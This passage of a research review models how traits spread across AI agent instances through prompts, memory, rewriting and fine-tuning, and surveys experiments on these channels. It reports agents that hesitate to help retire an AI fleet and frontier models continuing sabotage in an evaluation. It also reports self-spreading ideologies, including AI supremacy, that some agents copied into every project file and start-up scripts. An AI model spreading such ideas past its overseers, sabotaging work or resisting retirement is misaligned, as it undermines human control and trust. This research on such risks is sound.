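To measure such a bias, researchers can let a model copy and revise without any selection. In the basic experiment of *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model rewrote a program 300 times in a row, and every valid rewrite became the starting point for the next. The chains began from small, medium and large programs and used 50 differently worded instructions, so researchers could test how much the programs' convergence depended on the wording. Pilgrim and colleagues ran their toy market without incentives for a similar reason.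 People introduce such biases too. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the Price equation to jointly edited knowledge and uses the term "biased reconstruction" for non-random changes that contributors may make to what they pass on.

Merging files can matter even more than rewriting them. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* points out that the standard equation makes structural assumptions that limit its scope, including that each descendant has a single parent. Frank's version lets a descendant count partly towards each of several parents. Suppose engineers build every new file from two old ones, chosen at random, and keep all the notes from both. The share of files with the extension note would rise from 10 to 19 percent in one cycle, with no copying advantage. If they kept only the notes that both files contained, the share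 would fall to 1 percent. The covariance is zero in both cases, so the whole change is in the transmission term.

Frank also gives a version of the equation in which the transmission term averages Δz over all parents equally, regardless of fitness. This makes mutation bias easier to calculate, but it can mislead. For example, the average includes files so cluttered that any instance copying them would delete half the notes, even if no instance ever copies them.

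### Luck

If 100 files carry the note, the expected number after one cycle is 109. If engineers choose files at random except for the 10 percent preference, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 10. The note therefore becomes less common in roughly one cycle in six, even though selection favours it.

Luck matters most when a note is new. Suppose one file has the note, and the number of copies it leaves each cycle follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of many independent, unlikely events, with an average of 1.1. The file then has a 33 percent chance of leaving no copies in the first cycle. Each copy it does leave faces the same risk in the next. The chance q that the note eventually dies out satisfies q = e^(1.1(q − 1)), which gives about 82 percent. If ten instances write the note in ten different files, the chance that all ten lineages die out is about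 14 percent.

In a fleet of 1,000 files, a note that starts in a single file and has no advantage has a 0.1 percent chance of spreading to every file by drift, compared with about 18 percent for the extension note. The table shows results for advantages of different sizes. The cycle counts and the last column assume perfect copying, and the cycle counts also ignore chance.

| Copying advantage | Cycles from 10 percent to half | Cycles from one file in 1,000 to half | Loss rate that stops a rare note | Chance that a single new note dies out |
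|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 221 | 694 | 1 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 23 | 73 | 9 percent | 82 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 | 17 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 100 percent | 3 | 10 | 50 percent | 20 percent |

Luck also makes selection harder to measure. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that chance can inflate the covariance in the Price equation, which is the selection term. Gardner removes chance from this term by defining fitness as the expected number of offspring. But an operator can't observe expected numbers and has to estimate them over many cycles or files.

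The Poisson calculation treats each copying decision as independent. But outcomes for instances of one model are often correlated, since, as Lo and Zhao point out, a failure in their common weights or infrastructure can affect all of them at once. A note can then increase copying on average and still disappear. Suppose files with the note leave twice as many copies as the others in half of the cycles. In the other half, money is tight, managers close projects when asked for more time, and files with the note leave a fifth as many copies as the others. The average of these two factors is 1.1. But one good cycle and one bad one together multiply the ratio of files with the note to files without it by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the note disappears over repeated cycles.

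Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse a more extreme case. Copies of an agent choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent only those that followed the rule do. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reproducing, but a lineage made up of such copies dies out the first time only rule-followers reproduce. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80 percent of copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule, although each copy then has only a 68 percent chance of reproducing. This exact split depends on the assumption that unsuccessful copies leave no offspring.

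### When instances pass on what they learn

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao use the same kind of model to work out how quickly a population adjusts when its environment changes. Each individual takes action a with probability f and action b otherwise. Action a succeeds with probability p, and in any generation the same action succeeds for everyone. Individuals that chose it leave m offspring, and the others leave none. The expected growth rate of a lineage is

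log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall from this maximum growth regret.

In their numerical example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, with f = 0.6, and the rest still have f = 0.4. The adapted lineage has a growth advantage of about 0.081 per generation on a logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to leaving 1.08 times as many offspring, so it is close to the advantage of the extension note. They compare three ways in which the population can adapt:

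| Mechanism | What changes in each generation | Generations until regret falls to 1 percent of its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the shares of the two lineages | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10 percent of its remaining gap, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it also tries a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

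Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the best variant starts out rare. The average behaviour of the population hardly changes until the adapted lineage is common, and the lineage has to grow from 0.01 percent of the population to about 90 percent to bring regret down to 1 percent. Lo and Zhao call the extra delay from starting rare the seed penalty. With these numbers, making the adapted lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. The penalty has no upper limit, and selection can't produce a behaviour that no member of the population has at the start.

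Inherited learning removes this limit because the other lineage can improve without being replaced. It closes 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by about 19 percent per generation. After 22 generations, about 1 percent of the regret remains, even without the adapted lineage.

But learning isn't always faster. If it closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations, more than under Darwinian evolution. The learning is slow, and it also weakens selection between the two lineages by making them more alike. Lo and Zhao prove that learning gives the faster long-run rate if the fraction of the gap it closes is above a threshold, which is about 8 percent in this example.

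A fleet with writable memory mostly resembles the Lamarckian case, because an instance writes down what it discovers during its run and the next instance starts with it. If instances can read their memory files but not change them, and engineers only choose which files to copy, the fleet is Darwinian. If instances draft several versions of a note, test them and keep the best, the fleet is closer to the agent-directed case.

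Suppose the extension note has no copying advantage, but instances have learned that asking for more time works, and in each cycle they add the note to 10 percent of the files that lack it. Half the files would have it after seven cycles, even if none had it at first. Selection with a 10 percent advantage would take 73 cycles to spread the note from one file to half of them. A fast spread through writable memory may therefore involve very little selection of files.

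Learning and selection can also favour different behaviours. In another version of the model, the evaluator that guides search and learning has the wrong target. The lineage approaches this target quickly, and even faster if it tries more variants. Selection still favours a lineage with the right behaviour, but may act very slowly. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the better lineage has an advantage of about 0.5 percent per generation. It would need roughly 450 generations to increase tenfold relative to the other.

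The model leaves out several things that matter in a fleet. It has no mutation, so neither lineage can acquire a new behaviour by chance. It treats both lineages as large, so the adapted one can't die out in its first few generations, although most single notes do. Copying errors only slow learning, and never cause the adapted lineage to lose learned behaviour. The rate of learning is also constant across generations, whereas an instance could leave a note about how to take better notes.

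## Experiments on inheritance: which channels carry a trait to the next instance

Those models assumed their loss rates. A rare note with a 10 percent copying advantage disappears if more than about 9 percent of copies fail to preserve it. The actual loss rate depends on how the text gets from one instance to the next. Software may copy the text character by character, an instance may rewrite it, or a developer may train the next model on it.

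Researchers have tested all of these channels, although few set out to study inheritance. Most measured the similarity between two texts or two behaviors, not how many copies kept a trait. Their results also involve two kinds of loss. A text can change on its way to the next instance, or arrive intact but have little effect on what that instance does.

### Copying a prompt word for word

When software copies a system prompt, the text stays the same, so any loss is in behaviour. *persona self replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that shows how much a prompt can pass on by itself. The experimenters took a persona prompt from Reddit that tells the model its purpose is to become something, not to serve. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations that suited the persona and also gave the fine-tuned model the prompt.

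The original model wrote 50 test questions, some about its identity and some about everyday matters. The experimenters put each question to an exact copy of the original and to a rival, then asked the original which answer was its own. If it couldn't tell the answers apart, it would be right about half the time.

| Rival | Times the original picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o without the prompt | 50 of 50 |
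| Fine-tuned GPT-4o without the prompt | 48 of 50 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with the prompt (a second exact copy) | 26 of 50 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt | 11 of 50 |

Even a rival with the same fine-tuned weights was easy to spot if it lacked the prompt. When ordinary GPT-4o was given the prompt, the original mistook it for itself 39 times out of 50. A perfect copy would have fooled the original only about half the time, so the original could tell the two apart but usually chose wrongly. The experimenters had already rewritten the judging instructions once, because the original tended to choose exaggerated versions of itself, and they think another rewrite could reverse this result. Still, most of what made the persona recognisable came from the prompt.

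Those were answers to single questions. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tracked personas over more than 100 rounds of conversation, longer than 99.99 percent of the real conversations in a large public collection. The researchers gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut.

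As the dialogues went on, the models became worse at recalling the character's background, matching its style of speech and staying in character, and this decline was faster in the dialogues about ordinary tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same models gave with no persona. Models with a persona at first complied with harmful requests more often than models without one, but this difference also shrank. Even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within the models' limits, so the decline didn't happen because they ran out of room for the prompt. Another language model did most of the scoring, and its scores agreed substantially with a human's ratings of a sample of 250 answers.

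This fading does not necessarily accumulate over generations. If the operator's software gives each new instance the original prompt, the persona starts again at full strength. But if an instance writes its successor's instructions at the end of a long session, it may write them in something close to the model's default voice, so that the successor starts with the persona already faded. The experiment involved no handovers, so this is an inference, though studies of rewriting give it some support.

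### Rewriting and the pull towards a common text

Psychologists have long used transmission chains, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone, to study how stories change as people retell them. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The first instance received a human-written text and produced a new one, the second worked from that text, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers tested six models on 20 starting texts and ran each chain five times.

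They also varied the instruction. Instances had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step the researchers measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the value of each property at the end of a chain from its value in the starting text:

final value = I + s × starting value

The slope, s, is the fraction of the original difference between two texts that remains after 50 steps. Breeders estimate heritability from a similar slope, that of offspring on parents. If s is 1, a text that began 10 points more positive than another is still 10 points more positive at the end. If s is 0, all the chains end at about the same value wherever they began. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. They call the value towards which the chains move its position, which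 equals I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept.

A simple calculation shows how a weak pull can erase differences. Suppose each rewrite keeps a fraction r of the distance between a text's positivity, x, and the value that the model tends to produce, l. After n rewrites, the positivity is

x_n = l + rⁿ(x_0 − l)

The difference between two texts therefore also shrinks by a factor of rⁿ over n rewrites. If r is 0.95, copying would look very good after one rewrite, but 50 rewrites would leave less than 8 percent of the original difference. With verbatim copying, r is 1 and the difference never shrinks.

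Instances with the same weights and the same instruction have roughly the same l, so all lineages move towards the same place. The random choice of words adds new differences at each step, but later rewrites shrink these too. A distinctive note therefore has to spread before rewriting removes what distinguishes it. In the earlier example, a note with a 10 percent copying advantage took 23 cycles to go from a tenth of the files to half. If each cycle included a rewrite with r at 0.95, only about 31 percent of the note's original difference would remain by then.

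Perez and colleagues found some pull towards an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest when instances continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in nearly all chains it soon fell close to zero. But rephrasing preserved positivity fairly well.

Three chains of GPT-3.5 instances, one for each instruction, began with the same angry message from a veteran, who complained that a former friend had falsely accused him of lying and sneered at his service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, the message still ended the friendship for roughly the same reasons, but in calmer words. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become advice on building authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it was a loving farewell to someone who had died.

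Any of these could happen to memory notes. An instance that shortens a note is mostly rephrasing it. One that reads several old notes and writes up the lessons is closer to taking inspiration from them, so it will probably lose more of what distinguished them from other projects' notes.

Raising the temperature made the pull stronger for the two more constrained instructions, although we might expect more randomness to preserve variety. The direction of the pull also depended on the weights. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. When two models took turns in a chain, the attractor often, but not always, lay between the two models' own attractors.

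Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. Most sentences can be rephrased in many ways, but the models soon began to alternate between two versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two steps before. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match, this resemblance was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

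The cycle seems to occur because paraphrasing a good paraphrase can restore the original. Once a model has found two wordings to which it assigns high probability, each leads back to the other. Similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text, or translated it back and forth. Neither choosing at random among four differently worded instructions nor alternating among four models broke the cycle.

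This convergence is narrower than the one in the telephone experiment. Models with strong cycles tended to keep a sentence's meaning, so sentences with different meanings wouldn't end up the same. In a fleet, repeated polishing could therefore keep the instruction to run the tests but remove the unusual wording that had made one version more persuasive. Selection could still favour files that contain the instruction, but not one wording over another.

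*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also reports loss of content, in chains where models rephrased 30 news documents with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Both the wording and the meaning moved quickly away from the original. Llama stayed closest to it, followed by Mistral. Chains that combined the two did worse, and adding a third model, Gemma, gave the steepest decline, especially after 100 steps. Instances that share weights may therefore keep a text recognisable for longer than a mixed group would. However, drift from the original does not imply convergence, since texts can change a great deal and still differ from each other.

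All three studies used models that are now at least two years old, and newer ones may rewrite more faithfully.

### Prompts that reproduce themselves

If rewriting moves texts towards a stable form, some texts should come back unchanged. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues looked for such texts without giving the model a task. They fed it a text, used its reply as the next input, and repeated this many times. They ran each of three small models from 15 random starting points and counted a prompt as self-replicating only if the same text came back at regular intervals at least four times.

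Qwen, with half a billion weights, reached such a text after a median of 13 steps, and TinyDolphin, about twice as large, after 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, took about 191. Both smaller models drifted into repeated offers of help. Mistral kept returning to the same message but varied the words, for instance replacing "essential" with "vital", so meaning carried over from one text to the next more reliably than wording.

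Another experiment started with a group of five random prompts. At each step, Qwen or TinyDolphin replaced one prompt with a new text, using another prompt from the group as context. The texts became so alike that a new one typically differed from its predecessor by about two characters. They were mostly about a balanced lifestyle or willingness to help.

A self-replicating prompt has nearly perfect heredity, but selection has little to act on if every lineage ends up with the same prompt. If a model has several resting points, lineages at different ones could stay different for a long time, and selection could then act between them. Perez and colleagues found that the positivity of texts from both Llama models split into two groups, which suggests that these models may have more than one resting point. Even so, one text could become common just because more starting points lead to it.

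### Memory that survives a wiped context

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combined rewriting with stored files. It studied ideas that spread among AI agents by getting each agent to pass them on. In one set-up, each agent had its own workspace with an empty memory file and a file called SOUL.md, whose text the software added to the agent's system prompt. The software wiped the agent's context after each session, so an idea could last only if the agent had written it down.

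The first agent's SOUL.md contained an ideology and instructions to spread it. The agent exchanged messages with several fresh agents in separate sessions. Another language model then checked each fresh agent's files for material likely to make it spread the idea in its next session. Agents whose files contained such material went on to meet other fresh agents, and the chain continued for up to ten steps, or hops. If an encounter transmits the idea with probability p, the idea can keep spreading only if each carrier meets more than 1/p others. If p is one in five, for example, each carrier has to meet more than five.

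In some chains, agents kept passing the message on about as often but expressed less and less of the original ideology. One message began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark that they run on Linux. Another began as a call for AI rights, but by the late hops it had become only a request that agents treat the next mind as real and record that they had done so.

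Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for these changes. Each agent retold the idea in its own words, often making it more acceptable. Fresh agents also had a default SOUL.md with instructions to be resourceful and direct, and many were reluctant to replace it, especially Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two sets of instructions blended.

Some ideologies survived ten hops mostly intact after the researchers bred versions of them for this purpose. Several of these versions told agents to copy the text word for word, which moved it from a channel that changes the text to one that doesn't. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole SOUL.md with the text it received, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the material in separate files.

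The files also affected answers to questions unrelated to spreading the idea. When the researchers asked an agent for tips on retiring an outdated fleet of AI agents, it replied that it wasn't the right mind to advise on this because it had just read files about a promise among minds to value each other.

Retrieval can spread text without an agent having to copy it. In some systems, software stores incoming text verbatim, then later searches the store and adds matching passages to an instance's context. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe earlier attacks that spread this way. The text stays intact, but it influences an instance only if the search finds it.

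### Shared code and unfinished work

In their other set-up, Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents share a coding project for 30 turns each. Five could read and change the project's files. The sixth started with the ideology and could only send messages. Near the end, the researchers warned the agents that their contexts were about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write to memory. They counted an agent as a carrier only if its memory clearly argued for the ideology, so they measured what it had saved for its next session.

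The results depended heavily on the model and the idea. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Milder ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. Few agents took up the idea if the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission.

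Some Gemini agents used the project's files as a channel. One wrote a program that inserted the ideology at the top of every file that lacked it. Others added lines to a start-up file that runs when a new terminal session opens. These files remain after the agents have gone, and the program copies text exactly, without any further decision by a model. But the agents also exchanged messages throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have adopted the ideology from the files alone.

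Work products can also carry a trait, even when they contain no argument for it. An instance that finds a half-finished task may continue it in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built an evaluation of this for research sabotage. Its researchers generate a realistic work history in which an agent has already begun to sabotage a project, then place that history in a new instance's context and see whether the instance continues the sabotage.

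The researchers record whether the instance continues the sabotage, whether its reasoning matches its actions, and whether it notices that it is in a test or that the history is artificial. Early results suggest that frontier models sometimes continue misbehaviour in their context. This setup is probably close to an upper limit on what a work history can transmit, because the instance receives a complete record that appears to be its own. A stray comment in a shared file should have less influence. But an instance that recognises the history as fake may behave better than it would in real work. A broader evaluation in development adds other routes, including summaries, memory files and shared code.

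### Fine-tuning and subliminal learning

Training can pass on a trait even when nothing in the training data seems to be about it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also tended to prefer cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. Their teacher was an ordinary instance whose system prompt said it loved some animal. It continued random number sequences, and the researchers discarded any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student, which started from the same weights, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without showing it the teacher's system prompt. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions, such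 as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

Most students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines its size. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves after training. Before training, the rate was 8.9 percent. Each prompt in the table is a short statement that the model is Qwen or that it is ChatGPT.

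| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A preference for wolves could pass on almost completely or not at all, depending on choices unrelated to wolves. An adapter could be too small or too large to pass on the trait, and training all the weights instead of an adapter removed the effect. The best adapter rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins never passed on. Changing the system prompt after training usually hid the trait. When Nief and colleagues switched off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

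They suggest that the teacher's preference slightly alters which digits it chooses. At some ranks, the easiest way for an adapter to imitate those digits also makes the model more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This explanation may be incomplete, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

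Open examples of a trait pass it on more dependably, as the LessWrong experiment shows. In its second stage, the fine-tuned persona discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the discussion into a plan, and the two models produced 50 conversations to match it. The experimenters trained a fresh GPT-4o on only these conversations. They then asked models without the persona's prompt to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, and subtracted the average rating of the other six from the persona's rating.

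Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the original +0.88 and the successor +1.38. Training on the same conversations raised Llama-3.3-70B's score less, from 0.25 to 0.42. Each score comes from just four trials.

The experimenters repeated the recognition test. When the successor had the persona's prompt, the original picked its own answer 29 times out of 50, which is not clearly better than guessing. When the successor didn't have the prompt, the original picked its own answer 49 times. The experimenters take the 29 out of 50 as a sign of successful replication. But ordinary GPT-4o had also passed as the original when it had the prompt, so this test doesn't show that the training added anything. The ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that fine-tuning passed on a liking for the persona while the prompt still had to supply most of its manner.

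None of this training happens in a fleet whose weights stay fixed, so these results give no reason to expect a preference for wolves to spread when one instance reads another's numbers in an ordinary conversation. Influence through the context is a separate possibility, and Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues on agents that shift the dispositions of those they interact with, without either side noticing.

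Traits can pass through the weights if an operator trains on the fleet's own transcripts. The teacher in the wolf experiment was an instance with an unusual prompt, and removing every mention of wolves from its output didn't prevent transmission. If the operator gave the new weights to the whole fleet, every instance would change in the same way, so lineages would still have no inherited differences. Selection would need separate fine-tunes, such as one adapter for each customer, trained on that customer's past sessions.

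### The channels compared

| Channel | Fidelity | Capacity | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy of a prompt or file | Exact text, but its effect on behaviour fades in long conversations | As much as fits in the context | Operators and engineers, and instances with permission to edit the file |
| Summary or rewrite | Often keeps the main point at first, while tone, wording and detail move towards the model's habits | Whatever the instance chooses to keep | The instance that rewrites, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads |
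| Retrieved memory | Exact if software stores the text, otherwise the same as a rewrite | A large store, of which an instance usually reads a small part | Instances, users and sometimes outside agents that send messages |
| Shared code and other work | Exact for the files, unmeasured for the habits behind them | The whole project, though an instance may open only a few files | Any person or instance with access to the project |
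| Fine-tuning on examples of the trait | Good for stated preferences, weaker for a full persona without its prompt | Thousands of conversations or more | Developers and customers who can train the model, and instances only if they have training tools |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | From none to almost complete, depending on adapter size and prompt | Shown mainly for simple preferences | Anyone whose output enters the training data |

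## Experiments that add selection

In the telephone chains, every text passed to the next instance regardless of how well it had been rewritten, so the chains could show inheritance and mutation bias but not selection. A smaller group of studies adds selection by removing some agents and using others as templates for the replacements, depending on how the agents behave.

### Twenty prompts on one model

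Pilgrim and colleagues tested something close to a fleet of instances with shared weights. All 20 agents in their toy market ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer. The researchers switched off extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it replies, so agents could work through the problem only in their replies.

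The same model wrote the first 20 prompts by rewriting a two-sentence prompt about an arithmetic service. It could add or remove sentences and constraints, or change the framing.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they paid one unit for each output token and no fine for wrong answers. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

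The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rule or their results, so they couldn't adapt to the market individually. The population could adapt only through the replacement of prompts.

At first, the average agent lost money in both markets. In the accuracy market, it got 37 percent of answers right and lost about 215 units per round. It needed 80 percent to break even. In the token market, it used about 309 tokens per answer and lost about 209 units per round, and it could use no more than 100 tokens per answer to break even. At either rate of loss, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

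The researchers ran each market ten times. They also did ten runs of a neutral condition, in which the software removed agents and chose parents at random.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
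| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The surviving prompts suited their markets. In the accuracy market, they included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one contained the phrase "You are a silent calculator", and another contained "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

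Judging by the agent counts, the accuracy market made only about 19 replacements per run, fewer than the number of agents in the population, so some of the improvement probably came just from removing the worst founders. The token market made about 49 replacements per run, so inheritance had more opportunity to affect the results there.

### What the neutral condition separates

The neutral condition kept the rewriting and inheritance but made an agent's chance of being copied independent of its behaviour. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The covariance term in the Price equation is therefore zero on average, so a change that appears consistently across runs must come from the rewriting. Differences between runs also reflect drift.

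Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in this condition, about half as much as in the accuracy market. The rise has a p-value of 0.039 on its own, which many researchers would call significant, but 0.117 after Pilgrim and colleagues correct for having run 12 tests. They report no significant change and add that they can't rule out some mutation bias. With only ten runs, this result is weak evidence that the bias is zero. The prompts may have become more elaborate because the model tends to add detail when asked to vary a short text.

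If the bias is real, it affects the two markets differently. In the accuracy market it works in the same direction as selection, so the rise from 37 to 94 percent would overstate the effect of selection. A better comparison is between the final rounds, where the accuracy market reached 94 percent and the neutral condition reached 67 percent (p = 0.041 after correction). That comparison may understate the effect of selection, because the neutral populations went through about 48 replacements per run and so had more chances to accumulate the effects of rewriting.

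In the token market, the bias works against selection. Accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level and ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

By the end, agents in the token market used far fewer tokens per answer than neutral agents, a statistically clear difference. Agents in the accuracy market used somewhat more than neutral agents, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

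The neutral condition also shows that a family tree can look like evidence of selection when there was none. Random replacement alone reduced 20 founding lineages to fewer than seven, and the largest grew from 5 percent of the population to 32 percent. If we saw only that lineage and assumed steady growth, we would calculate a copying advantage of 9 or 10 percent per round, although it had none. The estimate is misleading because we picked the lineage after seeing that it had grown the most. The same crude calculation gives about 25 percent for the leading lineage in the token market, so a good part of that apparent advantage could also be luck.

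### Why accuracy fell when mistakes were free

Wrong answers carried no penalty in the token market, so selection didn't act on accuracy directly. Accuracy fell because it was linked to token use. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which selection on one trait changes another because the same inherited differences affect both.

Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the link comes from the model and not the market. A language model multiplies large numbers more reliably if it writes down intermediate results, because it can use them in later steps. A prompt that forbids any working saves tokens but takes those results away.

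Breeders have a version of their equation for this situation. If selection acts only on trait 1, the response of trait 2 is

Δz₂ = G₂₁ β₁

Here β₁ measures how strongly reproductive success depends on trait 1, and G₂₁ is the covariance between the inherited parts of the two traits. In the token market, β₁ is negative because agents that used more tokens reproduced less. G₂₁ is positive because prompts that led to more tokens also led to more correct answers. Their product is negative, so accuracy fell.

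In the token market, a single instruction to show no steps both saved money and caused mistakes. Editing the prompt would help only if it gave the agent another way to answer correctly in few words. This differs from the hitchhiking described earlier, in which a date format spread because it shared a folder with a useful note, and an engineer could separate the two by deleting a line.

The link between brevity and lower accuracy could disappear if the weights or tools changed. With a calculator, agents might become both brief and accurate under the same payment rule. So we can't tell from the payment rule alone which other traits will change with the selected one. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link researchers already knew about, and they expect others to be harder to anticipate.

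Pressure to use fewer tokens is common outside the laboratory because operators usually pay for them. If engineers copy the cheapest configurations without checking the work, they could spread carelessness in the same way. If they check answers before copying, selection for accuracy opposes selection for low token use. The researchers suggest testing such mixed incentives in a follow-up experiment.

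### How far the result reaches

The market shows that prompts can evolve on fixed weights in a system built for that purpose. The experimenters decided when agents would go bankrupt, who could replace them and how their prompts would change. They first ran a pilot, in which they adjusted some of the settings. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a computer search that repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates. They present it as an example of sufficient conditions for evolution, not as a model of a real market.

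The experiment's design probably made selection stronger than it would be in the software firm described earlier. An average agent could go bankrupt within five rounds, and only the top five survivors could become parents. Every agent faced the same problem at the same time, so none did well just because its job was easier. The researchers also asked for variation in every rewrite, whereas an instance updating a memory file will usually try to preserve what is useful.

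The paper reports no estimate of heritability based on comparing parents with offspring. Each new prompt is a rewrite of an old one, but that doesn't show how much of the parent's behaviour was preserved. The difference between the markets suggests that a good deal was inherited, especially in the token market, where most of the final agents were replacements. But culling also contributed to the difference, so heritability can't be calculated from the final averages.

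The data could be used to estimate inheritance directly, by regressing each new agent's token use on its parent's. The 30 runs included about 1,150 replacements with a known parent. The roughly 480 pairs from the neutral condition would be especially useful, because the software chose those parents without regard to their behaviour. The estimate would also help with the correlated response. The correlation of 0.82 describes how agents behaved, including the effects of chance, but the breeders' formula uses only the inherited part.

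### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had earlier combined inheritance and selection, but without a neutral control. Twelve agents played the Donor Game, in which each starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the software pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping its units.

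No two agents met twice, so an agent couldn't repay a favour directly. But donors saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor, along with similar information from up to three rounds back. An agent could therefore benefit from a reputation for generosity if others chose to reward it.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. All agents in a run used the same model, so selection could act only on differences in the strategies that the software put in their prompts. The differences between models come from populations that never competed with each other.

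Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o populations became slightly less cooperative in all five runs, and some Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved before cooperation collapsed. Claude populations developed cooperation in only three of their five runs. Average first-generation donations were 50, 53 and 54 percent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold, but the three successful runs would also have the three highest starting averages by chance one time in ten.

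They also consider whether selection caused the improvement at all. Suppose P is the average donation in one generation, S is the average among its survivors, and N is the average among the newcomers. If the survivors keep donating as before, then, since half the next generation are survivors and half are newcomers,

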